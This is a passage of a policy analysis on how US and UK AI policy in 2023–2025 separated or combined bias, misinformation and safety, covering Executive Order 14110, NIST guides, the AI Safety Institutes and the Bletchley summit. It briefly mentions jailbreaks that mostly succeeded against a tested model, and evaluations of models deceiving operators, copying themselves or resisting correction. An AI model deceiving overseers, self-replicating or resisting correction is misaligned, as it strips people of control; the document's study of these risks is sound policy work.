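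These thresholds applied only until Commerce set its own technical conditions. In the meantime, the amount of computing determined whether the rule covered a model. A company could not have avoided the rule by arguing that its model was harmless, and evidence of bias would not have brought a smaller model under it.

The company would have had to report on its training activities, including how it protects them from interference; on who owns and holds the model's weights, and how it guards them; and, under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), on the results of red-teaming and what it did to meet safety objectives. Only the third subject could include bias, depending on the date.

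The White House gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty, until 28 January 2024, but gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, until 26 July. For the months in between it supplied an interim list. The company had to include the results of any red-teaming it had conducted on four matters:

- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
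- the discovery of weaknesses in software and the development of exploits, which are ways of attacking through them
- "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events"
- the possibility that the model could copy or spread itself

The third item probably concerns what a model can do when its developer connects it to other software or to machines, though the wording is vague enough to suggest meddling in elections. The four items closely follow the first four topics in the red-teaming pledge of July 2023, where the third was tool use. When officials turned that voluntary list into the mandatory interim one, they left out the pledge's fifth topic, societal risks such as bias. This omission is the best evidence in the order that they saw a difference between the harms.

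Before NIST's guidance existed, a company that found its model wrote warmer job references for men could have kept the result to itself. A company that had never tested its model for biological weapons risks would have had no results to report, because the interim rule covered only tests already done. The order has companies report how their models performed in tests, but it does not have officials run those tests. It therefore does not support what Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the House Oversight Committee, which was that developers had to submit to "government-run red teaming".

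Once NIST had issued its guidance, the interim list would lapse, and the company would report how its model performed in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". That guidance would determine whether the company sent Commerce test results for bias as well as for weapons and cyberattacks, or only for the latter two.

NIST had grounds for either choice. The definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, and the White House had asked for guidelines on the "trustworthiness" of dual-use models as well as their safety and security. But the definition of those models and the interim list both leave out bias, and the word "relevant" suggests tests for the dangers that made a model reportable. Under the order's terms, bias results could enter the mandatory reports only through NIST's guidance.

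Even by that route, Section 4.2 only required companies to report. It set no pass mark and gave Commerce no power to block a release or change a model's answers. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) cites the defence analyst Michael Klare's argument that unsatisfactory test results could deter large customers, including the Defense Department, from buying a company's models.

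Commerce first issued a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Every quarter, companies would notify its Bureau of Industry and Security of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, and the bureau would keep the answers confidential. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that all or virtually all models in use were below the model threshold, so the example company may have had no real counterpart at the time.

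The proposal would have given the bureau a second way to ask about bias, regardless of NIST's guidance. It asked for the results of relevant red-teaming without specifying that the tests had to follow that guidance, and it copied the order's definition of red-teaming, which mentions discriminatory outputs. It also added a fourth subject, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models. The bureau attributed this to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, although that section lists only three subjects. But where the Federal Register notice explains why the bureau needed test results, it repeats the four matters on the interim list and doesn't mention bias. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

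### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The White House cited the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for section 4.2(a). Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, Title III lets it fund expanded production, and Title VII includes a power to gather information.

The White House did not specify which part of the Defense Production Act it was using. The Congressional Research Service thought Title VII "most likely", and Commerce's proposed rule confirmed this by relying on section 705, which is in that title. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

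Commerce argued in the Federal Register that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. It concluded that the government has to know who is building such models, whether they work reliably and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The government also has to prepare, in Commerce's view, for adversaries who use similar models to develop weapons. This reasoning plausibly justifies asking about weapons and cyberattacks, but it would be a strained justification for asking whether a chatbot stereotypes nurses as women. The choice of statute was therefore a reason to keep bias out of the reports.

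Opposition to the use of the act grew over the winter. In December 2023 Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, told the House Oversight Committee that the order invoked "extraordinary emergency powers". But she also said that it mostly had agencies manage particular high-risk uses of AI rather than regulating the technology itself, which she called "a critical distinction". In February the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the commerce secretary to object. Their leader, Sean Reyes of Utah, argued in a statement that the administration could not "simply bypass congressional authority". By the March hearing Mace was calling the use of the act "illegal".

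Chilson made the fullest legal case, with three arguments. The first is that the act exists to increase production for defence, whereas section 4.2 of the order makes companies file reports on commercial products and may discourage them from building large models at all. The government usually uses the information power in section 705 of the act for surveys that show where it should pay for more capacity. The second is that making laws is Congress's job, and Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills. The third is that the act is an emergency power and there was no emergency, since the United States led the world in AI and, according to the order itself, capabilities were advancing rapidly.

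The argument about production is the strongest of these. The bureau's ordinary surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains and finances. Asking for safety test results every quarter, with no end date, looks much more like regulation. The argument about Congress adds less because it depends on the others. Congress has already permitted these demands if the 1950 act covers them, and they are unlawful if it doesn't, whether or not any bills are pending.

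One weakness of the emergency argument is that the words of section 705 that Commerce quoted do not require an emergency, and the bureau uses the provision for routine studies of industry. The White House did invoke a national emergency elsewhere in section 4.2, but for a separate requirement that cloud computing companies report foreign customers who train large models. For that requirement, it cited an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

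To show that there was no emergency, Chilson went through the harms in section 1: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition. Chilson told the subcommittee that most of these were ordinary matters of consumer protection, civil rights, labour and competition law, and added in a footnote that the First Amendment limits what any branch of government can do about disinformation. A critique from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, similarly described the order as driven by "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination, before turning to its use of the act. Yet section 4.2 did not require reports on any of these harms. The White House had listed them beside national security in the statement of purpose, which made it easy for opponents to make the reporting duty look unrelated to defence. Chilson addressed the national security risks separately,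 arguing that the act covers only threats to industry's ability to supply what defence needs.

Turner Lee answered, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript, that the president had turned to the act because Congress had not legislated. This explains the choice politically, but Congress's failure to legislate doesn't give a president new powers. No court decided the question before the order was revoked.

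The argument resumed in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein compared the two cases in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Biden had used Title VII to ask for information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government compel a company to supply its products. Rozenshtein thought the 2023 order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't cover AI. He also noted that Republicans had called Biden's much milder use of the act "overreach".

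## What the agencies did with the order

NIST released several documents on 26 July 2024, its deadline for guidance on red-teaming. Its guide to the risks of generative AI lists bias alongside weapons and misinformation, but its draft guide to the misuse of powerful models leaves bias out. NIST wrote the two guides for different clauses of the order, which largely determined whether companies would have to report test results for bias.

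### Twelve risks in one list

NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1, in response to section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of the order, which asked for a generative AI companion to its 2023 framework. NIST calls the guide a profile, meaning a version of the framework adapted to one technology. Its use is voluntary. NIST linked each of the guide's twelve risks to characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the last column below shows whether "safe" was one of them.

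| Risk | Main concern | Linked to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes |
| 2. Confabulation | Confident false statements, often called hallucinations | Yes |
| 3. Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime, stereotypes | Yes |
| 4. Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal information | Yes |
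| 5. Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions | Yes |
| 6. Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, overly uniform output | No |
| 7. Human-AI configuration | Relying on AI too much, or becoming attached to it | Yes |
| 8. Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Yes |
| 9. Information security | Cyberattacks that use AI, and attacks on AI systems | Yes |
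| 10. Intellectual property | Copying of protected work | No |
| 11. Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent | Yes |
| 12. Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data and software from other suppliers | Yes |

The list puts weapons first because it is alphabetical and "CBRN" begins with a C. The numbering does not indicate how serious each risk is.

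NIST linked ten of the twelve risks to safety, including carbon emissions. Harmful bias is one of the two exceptions, consistent with the 2023 framework, which puts bias under "fair". But NIST treated misinformation as a safety matter and defined it very broadly, to include content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction". Taken literally, that covers many newspaper columns and most satire. The examples are narrower, such as a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly moved the stock market.

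NIST was more cautious about including catastrophic risks. It considered only risks for which there was already evidence, so its list leaves out AI that escapes human control. It reported recent research in which language models gave minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine provides. In a footnote, NIST quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model without its fifth condition, which concerns serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Without that condition, the definition covers almost any large language model.

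In another footnote, NIST mentions an optional way to sort the twelve risks, with bias under technical malfunctions and both weapons and misinformation under misuse by people. This division is sensible because a model can be biased without anyone intending it, whereas someone has to decide to build a weapon or run a propaganda campaign. NIST did not arrange the guide this way.

Most of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Some actions combine the harms in a single task. In action MG-2.2-005, NIST advised organisations to "analyze GAI output for harmful content, potential misinformation, and CBRN-related or NCII content". (GAI is generative AI, and NCII is nonconsensual intimate imagery.) A chemist can usually tell whether instructions would produce a toxin, but whether a paragraph about a vaccine is misinformation may depend on evidence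 that is still coming in. NIST did not say who should judge. The tags on this action look more hasty than deliberate, since NIST included harmful bias, which the action doesn't mention, but left out information integrity, which covers misinformation.

Action MG-3.2-005 goes further, recommending filters to stop a model from generating "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Filtering false statements raises more questions about free expression than filtering illegal images, because most false statements are legal. NIST tagged the action with information integrity and not with confabulation, its term for a model's own mistakes, such as invented court cases. Any developer would want to reduce those mistakes, and NIST may have had them in mind. This suggestion gives more support to later complaints about censorship than anything else in the profile.

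The profile classifies bias inconsistently. Under safety evaluation, NIST suggested checking training data for harmful bias along with extremism, violence and weapons information. But it put the main tests for bias in a separate part on fairness, where it recommended comparing results between demographic groups and using pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. When it advised organisations to have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, it tagged the advice as relevant to weapons, information security and information integrity, but not bias.

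Much of the advice on information integrity concerns provenance and, like the companies' watermarking pledge, does not address whether content is true. A developer could follow all of the advice and still let its model argue any side of any political question.

### The draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024) is much narrower. The institute, a new body inside NIST, wrote it for section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order, the clause on red-teaming guidance, and quoted the definition of a dual-use foundation model with all five conditions. It defined misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The scope section excludes "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" and refers readers to the Blueprint, the 2023 framework and the generative AI profile for those topics.

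A developer following the draft would write threat profiles before training the model. Each profile names a type of attacker, a harmful task and the ability that would help, for instance a novice who wants to make a nerve agent and needs advice on the chemistry. The developer would estimate how much the model adds to what the attacker could already find elsewhere, and decide how much risk to accept. It would then test the finished model on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one, and have outside red teams try to get past the safeguards. If the risk was still too high, the developer would delay, restrict or cancel the release. The institute thought it might sometimes be right not to develop the model at all. Little of this procedure would apply to bias, which usually involves no attacker.

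The document keeps some of the order's wider language. Its glossary repeats the order's definition of red-teaming, including the reference to discriminatory outputs. Its introduction mentions the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation" but leaves out the order's reference to evading human control, so a reader could easily take the phrase to mean propaganda. The list of misuses does not otherwise include misinformation. It does include sexual images of children and intimate images of real people, which are serious harms but not catastrophic risks in the usual sense.

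The draft was also too narrow for some people who worry about catastrophe. The US AI Safety Institute had explicitly left out accidental harms. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the draft as an important step but asked for later guidance on accidents and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

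The choice of clause mattered because the order tied the mandatory company reports to NIST's red-teaming guidance, which was the misuse draft, not the generative AI profile. If the draft had become final, the guidance behind the reports would have covered weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images, with no instruction to test for bias. NIST had not finished the draft when Trump revoked the order, so the order's interim list, which also left out bias, arguably applied until then.

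The institute released a second version in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. More than 70 experts had commented on the first, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The new version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The institute removed the ambiguous phrase about deception from the list of misuses and replaced the explicit exclusion of bias with a general statement that the guide "does not address all important risks". The guide still covered only deliberate misuse.

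In a fact sheet of 26 July, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), the White House put what NIST had separated back under one heading, "Managing Risks to Safety and Security". The heading covers the profile, the misuse draft, a report on synthetic content and an appeal to technology companies to curb image-based sexual abuse. The fact sheet's summary of the profile mentions neither bias nor misinformation, so someone who read only the fact sheet would not have known that the profile, which it listed as safety work, dealt with both.

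The administration continued to treat synthetic content mainly as a question of where content came from. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (October 2024) reported that the Commerce Department had finished its report on synthetic content and that NIST had started a challenge to improve methods for detecting AI-generated content. According to the document, Biden's reason was that the public has a right to know when AI has generated something.

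### The AI Safety Institute's brief and its tests

US AISI began with a broader brief than its misuse guidance suggests. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023 while visiting Britain for the AI summit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, privacy, transparency and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". This plan clearly bundled bias with dangerous capabilities by giving a safety institute a task from civil rights policy.

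When the institute was founded, its parent department, the Department of Commerce (2023), described the same plan without mentioning bias. It emphasised the most advanced models and standards for authenticating AI-generated content. Sandle and Shepardson (2023) reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, also spoke of known and emerging risks from "frontier" models.

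Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. NIST also credits Tabassi in the generative AI profile, and the institute's misuse draft refers readers to that profile by name. The institute therefore must have known what the rest of NIST was writing when it decided to leave bias out of its misuse guidance.

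The institute also had a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, with about 280 members by autumn 2024, according to the Department of Commerce. Its working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The consortium therefore grouped a wider range of subjects under the institute's name than the institute's own tests covered.

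Those tests depended on access to unreleased models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The aim was joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), so either company could have stopped cooperating.

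The institute published two evaluations of unreleased models before Biden left office, both carried out with UK AISI. The November 2024 report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December report covered OpenAI's o1. Both evaluations examined biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and the ability to write software and develop AI. The cyber tests were exercises in which the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. The testers also checked Claude's safeguards by trying publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Most of the jailbreaks worked.

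Neither evaluation measured bias, misinformation or political content, although the institute's founding brief included algorithmic discrimination. Two reports are a small sample, and the institute may have done other, unpublished work, but these were its main public tests of commercial models under Biden. Their subjects were much closer to the order's interim list than to the profile's twelve risks.

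### Rights and safety as separate categories

The Office of Management and Budget dealt with both subjects in one memorandum, M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* introduced it as the first government-wide policy on federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies had to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them (O'Brien, 2024, *U.S. agencies must show their AI tools aren't harming people*). The deadline for most uses was 1 December 2024.

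The budget office defined two categories of AI use. A use was "safety-impacting" if the AI's output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. It was "rights-impacting" if the output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential government services. Software that helps control a dam would normally belong in the safety category, and software that screens benefit applications in the rights category.

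The budget office required agencies to take some of the same steps for safety-impacting and rights-impacting uses of AI, including an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions and continued monitoring. For rights-impacting uses alone, they also had to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination, consult affected groups, and give people a way to contest a decision. The office thus covered both kinds of harm in one document while distinguishing between them.

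Some tools could belong in both categories. Harris told reporters that veterans' hospitals wanting to use AI for diagnosis would first have to show that it did not produce "racially biased diagnoses", according to The Washington Times (2024). A biased diagnosis is unfair and can also leave a patient without treatment. The budget director, Shalanda Young, said agencies would have to monitor AI for mistakes and "guard against the risk of discrimination", Fox News reported.

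The memorandum also lists uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including using AI to block, remove, hide or limit the reach of protected speech. The administration therefore treated the suppression of lawful speech as a danger that agencies had to assess and control under its main rules for federal AI. This counts somewhat against the idea that its AI policy was designed for censorship. But the rules covered AI that agencies used themselves, and would not have applied to an official who asked a company to change its chatbot.

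The budget office encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask vendors for the results of red-teaming for the discriminatory, misleading, unsafe and similar outputs listed in the order. This grouped bias, misinformation and safety in one test. A vendor would have had a legal duty to comply only if it had signed a contract that included the request.

### What was binding on private developers

Only the Commerce Department's January 2024 survey, which relied on the Defense Production Act, directly compelled AI developers to do anything. It required them only to answer questions, and the interim list of test results left out both bias and misinformation.

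In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule that could have covered bias through its definition of red-teaming. It accepted comments until 11 October but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the proposal, but the Defense Production Act was still in force, so a later administration could in principle have made similar demands.

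| Measure | Bias | Misinformation or deceptive content | Described as safety work | Binding on private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI's founding brief, November 2023 | Included | Watermarking and authentication | Yes | No |
| Commerce survey, January 2024 | Not on the interim list | Not on the interim list | Yes, for the test results | Yes, a duty to report |
| Budget office guidance, March 2024 | Included, mainly under rights | Included in advice on buying generative AI | Separate categories for rights and safety | Only through contracts |
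| Generative AI profile, July 2024 | Included, mostly under fairness | Included and linked to "safe" | Yes, by the White House | No |
| Misuse draft, July 2024 | Excluded | Not listed by name | Yes | No |
| Synthetic content report, 2024 | Not its subject | Included | Yes, by the White House | No |
| Proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | Possible through a definition | Not listed by name | Yes | Never took effect |
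| US AISI's published evaluations, late 2024 | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | No |

The work that the administration called safety therefore covered bias and misinformation, most clearly in the institute's founding brief and the generative AI profile. No federal rule required private developers to follow either one.

A company's lawyers may still prefer to follow voluntary federal guidance, because a plaintiff could later ask why the company ignored it. Colorado's AI law, passed in May 2024 to address algorithmic discrimination, gave companies a possible defence if they complied with NIST's risk management framework and had found and fixed the violation themselves. A developer might reasonably have studied the profile for these reasons, but the pressure to do so would have come from courts, customers and state legislators. A developer that declined to install NIST's suggested filter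 for "false" content would not have broken any federal rule.

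## The UK summit's narrower scope and the dispute over it

The United Kingdom hosted about 150 politicians, company heads, academics and campaigners at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had named the meeting the AI Safety Summit, so his officials had to decide which harms counted as safety issues. They started with a very broad definition of safety but put few subjects on the agenda. By the end of the summit, they had included most of the subjects they first left out.

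### A broad definition and a short agenda

The UK government set out the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), published on 26 September and updated on 31 October. It said AI safety had no universally agreed definition and proposed to treat it as the work of preventing AI from causing harm and limiting any harm it does cause. The definition covered both intended and unintended harms, whether they affected one person or the whole world, and included physical, psychological and economic ones. Someone who loses a job offer to a biased hiring program has suffered an economic harm, so bias is a safety problem under this definition, though it would not be under NIST's narrower engineering definition.

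The summit would focus on misuse, such as an attacker using a model to plan a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. Officials also limited the discussion to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. These specialised systems could include a program for designing proteins but not one for sorting job applications.

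The UK government acknowledged misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider societal risks, but argued that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best places to deal with them. These included the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, and the UK's own white paper on AI regulation. Officials wanted a small, focused discussion that did not duplicate this work.

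| Document | Definition of AI safety | Risks in scope | Where bias goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK summit introduction, September 2023 | Preventing and mitigating harms of many types | Misuse and loss of control, mainly at the frontier | Other international forums and domestic policy |
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, societal risks | The red-teaming pledge under Safety, and two pledges under Trust |
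| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | None | Almost every area of AI policy | Mainly a separate section on civil rights, but also the definition of red-teaming |

The British government defined safety to include bias but left bias off its list of priorities, while the White House included bias in a safety test without defining safety. The two governments also covered different models. The US commitments left out GPT-4 and its rivals. The British wording included models that matched the most advanced ones at the time, and officials later published a paper that named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

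Critics responded within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traced the term "frontier AI" to an OpenAI white paper of 6 July, and noted that four companies had used it to name an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, had complained in July that the term's meaning kept shifting, which let existing models escape regulation. The government's wording partly addressed this complaint, since it covered the leading chatbots but left out most narrow systems.

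The government had cited the white paper as the place where Britain was dealing with bias and misinformation, but Infosecurity Magazine quoted Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, as saying that it "makes no regulatory changes". If she was right, Britain's domestic approach to those problems consisted mostly of existing law.

Britain was referring bias to international forums, but some countries at the summit did not belong to several of them. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted nine countries at the summit, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Their absence from these groups was a good reason to hold a new meeting about frontier AI, and also a reason to discuss bias there.

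### How the agenda widened

The summit's scope stayed strictly narrow for less than three weeks. On 16 October, UK officials released the schedule, *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), which had four sessions on risks: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last would cover election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Downing Street's press release promoting Sunak's speech of 26 October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented these discussions as an addition to the summit's focus, but they had been on the schedule for ten days.

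The UK government published a long discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, alongside the speech. Its chapter on risks has sections on societal harms, misuse and loss of control, in that order. Officials said the paper did not represent government policy, but it gave delegates a much fuller account of bias than the introduction had. Models learn stereotypes from digitised books and websites, and removing race and gender from the training data has generally not fixed this, because a model can infer both from details such as names and places.

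The UK government classified false content by intent. It listed deliberate disinformation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and unintended falsehoods under societal harms. Its examples of societal harms included a chatbot suggesting a toxic substance as medicine and one promoting "skewed or radical views" because it tends to agree with its user. The medical example is clearly dangerous, but "skewed" views are often lawful opinions, and officials did not say how a tester would recognise them.

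They also offered a technical reason for connecting bias with loss of control. Discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", they wrote, since the developers did not intend it. As examples of misaligned systems already in use, their section on loss of control cited medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients. The comparison is partly right. A hiring program that marks down women has learned to imitate past hiring rather than to pick good employees, as its owner wanted, and a more capable system might pursue a mistaken goal in the same way. But the hiring program does not resist correction by its owner, and such resistance is most of what makes loss of control frightening.

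On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). One paragraph lists safety and bias mitigation as separate items, along with fairness, privacy and several other matters to be addressed. It also notes the risk of deceptive content and calls all of these issues critically important. The next paragraph covers "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, including misuse, problems of control, and the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

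Bias appears only in the first of those paragraphs, but disinformation appears in the second. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about cases where frontier AI might "amplify risks such as disinformation". They did not define disinformation, and would probably have struggled to agree on a definition, since they included China and Saudi Arabia, whose governments punish speech that most democracies protect. Their joint agenda for future work concerned frontier risks, so it covered disinformation at least in part, while they affirmed the need to address bias only in general terms.

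The session on society went further than the declaration. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford University, chaired it, and its conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023). Her group concluded that existing frontier AI posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted technical evaluations to include "societal metrics", and recommended known solutions from "trust and safety", or content moderation. The session on loss of control, the danger that "existential" usually describes in AI policy, concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk".

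The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that delegates found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing, but disagreed about which risks should come first. Many wanted governments to tackle current and frontier risks at the same time. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, without China, backed government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) says the tests would address "national security, safety and societal risks". That phrase lists safety and societal risks separately, although the title calls all of the tests safety testing.

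### What Britain's new institute would test

The largest departure from the narrow scope was the institute that Britain founded that week. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced on 26 October that UK AISI would examine "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. He had argued just before that companies should not mark their own homework, not least because only governments can properly assess risks to national security. This is a good argument for a government laboratory that tests for weapons risks, but it gives no reason for the same laboratory to test for bias, which universities and charities were already doing.

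The government launched the institute on 2 November. Its plan, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives four areas for early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry and obtaining weapons, and also with persuasion and large-scale disinformation campaigns
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions
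- **System safety and security:** whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

The institute's remit was as wide as Sunak had promised, but the UK government did not expect one test to cover it. For dual-use capabilities, the institute would draw heavily on specialists inside and outside government, and some of the work required access to very sensitive knowledge. For societal impacts, it might do part of the work after a model's release, using records of how people used the model and reports of what went wrong. It would also build on the work of outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Testers can ask a model about nerve agents before its release, but its effect on how a country votes or which patients get treatment depends on who uses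 it and for what.

The UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave only one example of the tools the institute might build for regulators, a way to analyse training data for bias. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed independent evaluations "across the spectrum of risks". None of the company leaders quoted in the release objected to the breadth of the institute's remit.

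The institute had little power over the companies. It was not a regulator, and it would not certify systems as safe or have a say over their release. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. If it had found that a model gave biased advice, it could have told the developer, published the finding or informed ministers.

Just over five weeks after leaving bias and misinformation to other forums, the UK government included both in the remit of its new AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). The US AI Safety Institute, which the US government announced a day before the British launch, also had algorithmic discrimination in its founding brief. The two institutes' remits were much closer to each other than the summit's scope was to the American approach.

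### The vice president's speech

The most forceful case against the narrow agenda came from a guest. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, spoke at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. She began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which people call existential threats because they could endanger humanity. Then she turned to harms that were already happening and that, to many people, "also feel existential":

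- an old man whose health insurance ends because of a faulty algorithm
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes
- a young father who goes to prison because facial recognition misidentified him
- people around the world who can no longer tell fact from fiction because of AI-made misinformation and disinformation, which she asked her audience to consider existential for democracy

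Harris added that, to define AI safety, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

Her argument depends on using "existential" in two senses. A wrongful conviction can destroy a family, and it is reasonable to say that a government should care about that as well as about extinction, but the two problems do not necessarily need the same institutions. The insurance and facial recognition examples also involve specialised systems, which neither the summit's agenda nor the US commitments covered, so calling them "AI safety" issues would not by itself have brought them into any of the planned tests.

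In her speech, Harris defined AI safety to include misinformation and disinformation, which the executive order had not done. A few minutes later she said that developers would have to submit "the results of AI safety testing" to the government. Under her definition, companies would have had to report on misinformation and bias, but the order's interim list of reportable tests included neither.

### Complaints from outside and inside the summit

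On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). Signatories included Amnesty International and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions. They objected to the agenda's focus on remote existential risks from frontier systems, "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They also objected that the guest list had little room for workers and other people already affected by AI.

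The letter's examples show that a broad idea of AI safety did not have to include policing what people say, which is relevant to the later argument about censorship. The examples are dismissal by algorithm, unfair treatment in a loan application, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and big companies squeezing out small businesses and artists, all things that companies or police forces do to people. The passages that Cantwell-Corn published contain no mention of misinformation and no call to restrict speech, and one signatory was Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression.

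Many of the groups that weren't invited met elsewhere. The AI Fringe (2023) ran events in London and around the country to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. CSIS reported that most civil society organisations that came for the summit gathered at the British Library, and that some saw the narrow scope as corporate interests taking over AI safety. Frank considered Harris's speech a more diplomatic version of their criticism, and thought policymakers were underestimating the distrust.

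Some of the campaigners who attended the summit published their own statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), hosted by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Its twelve signatories asked governments to regulate "the full range of risks", beginning with real enforcement of laws that already applied to AI. They included Schaake and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so at least one organisation concerned with catastrophic risk was willing to put present harms first in a public statement.

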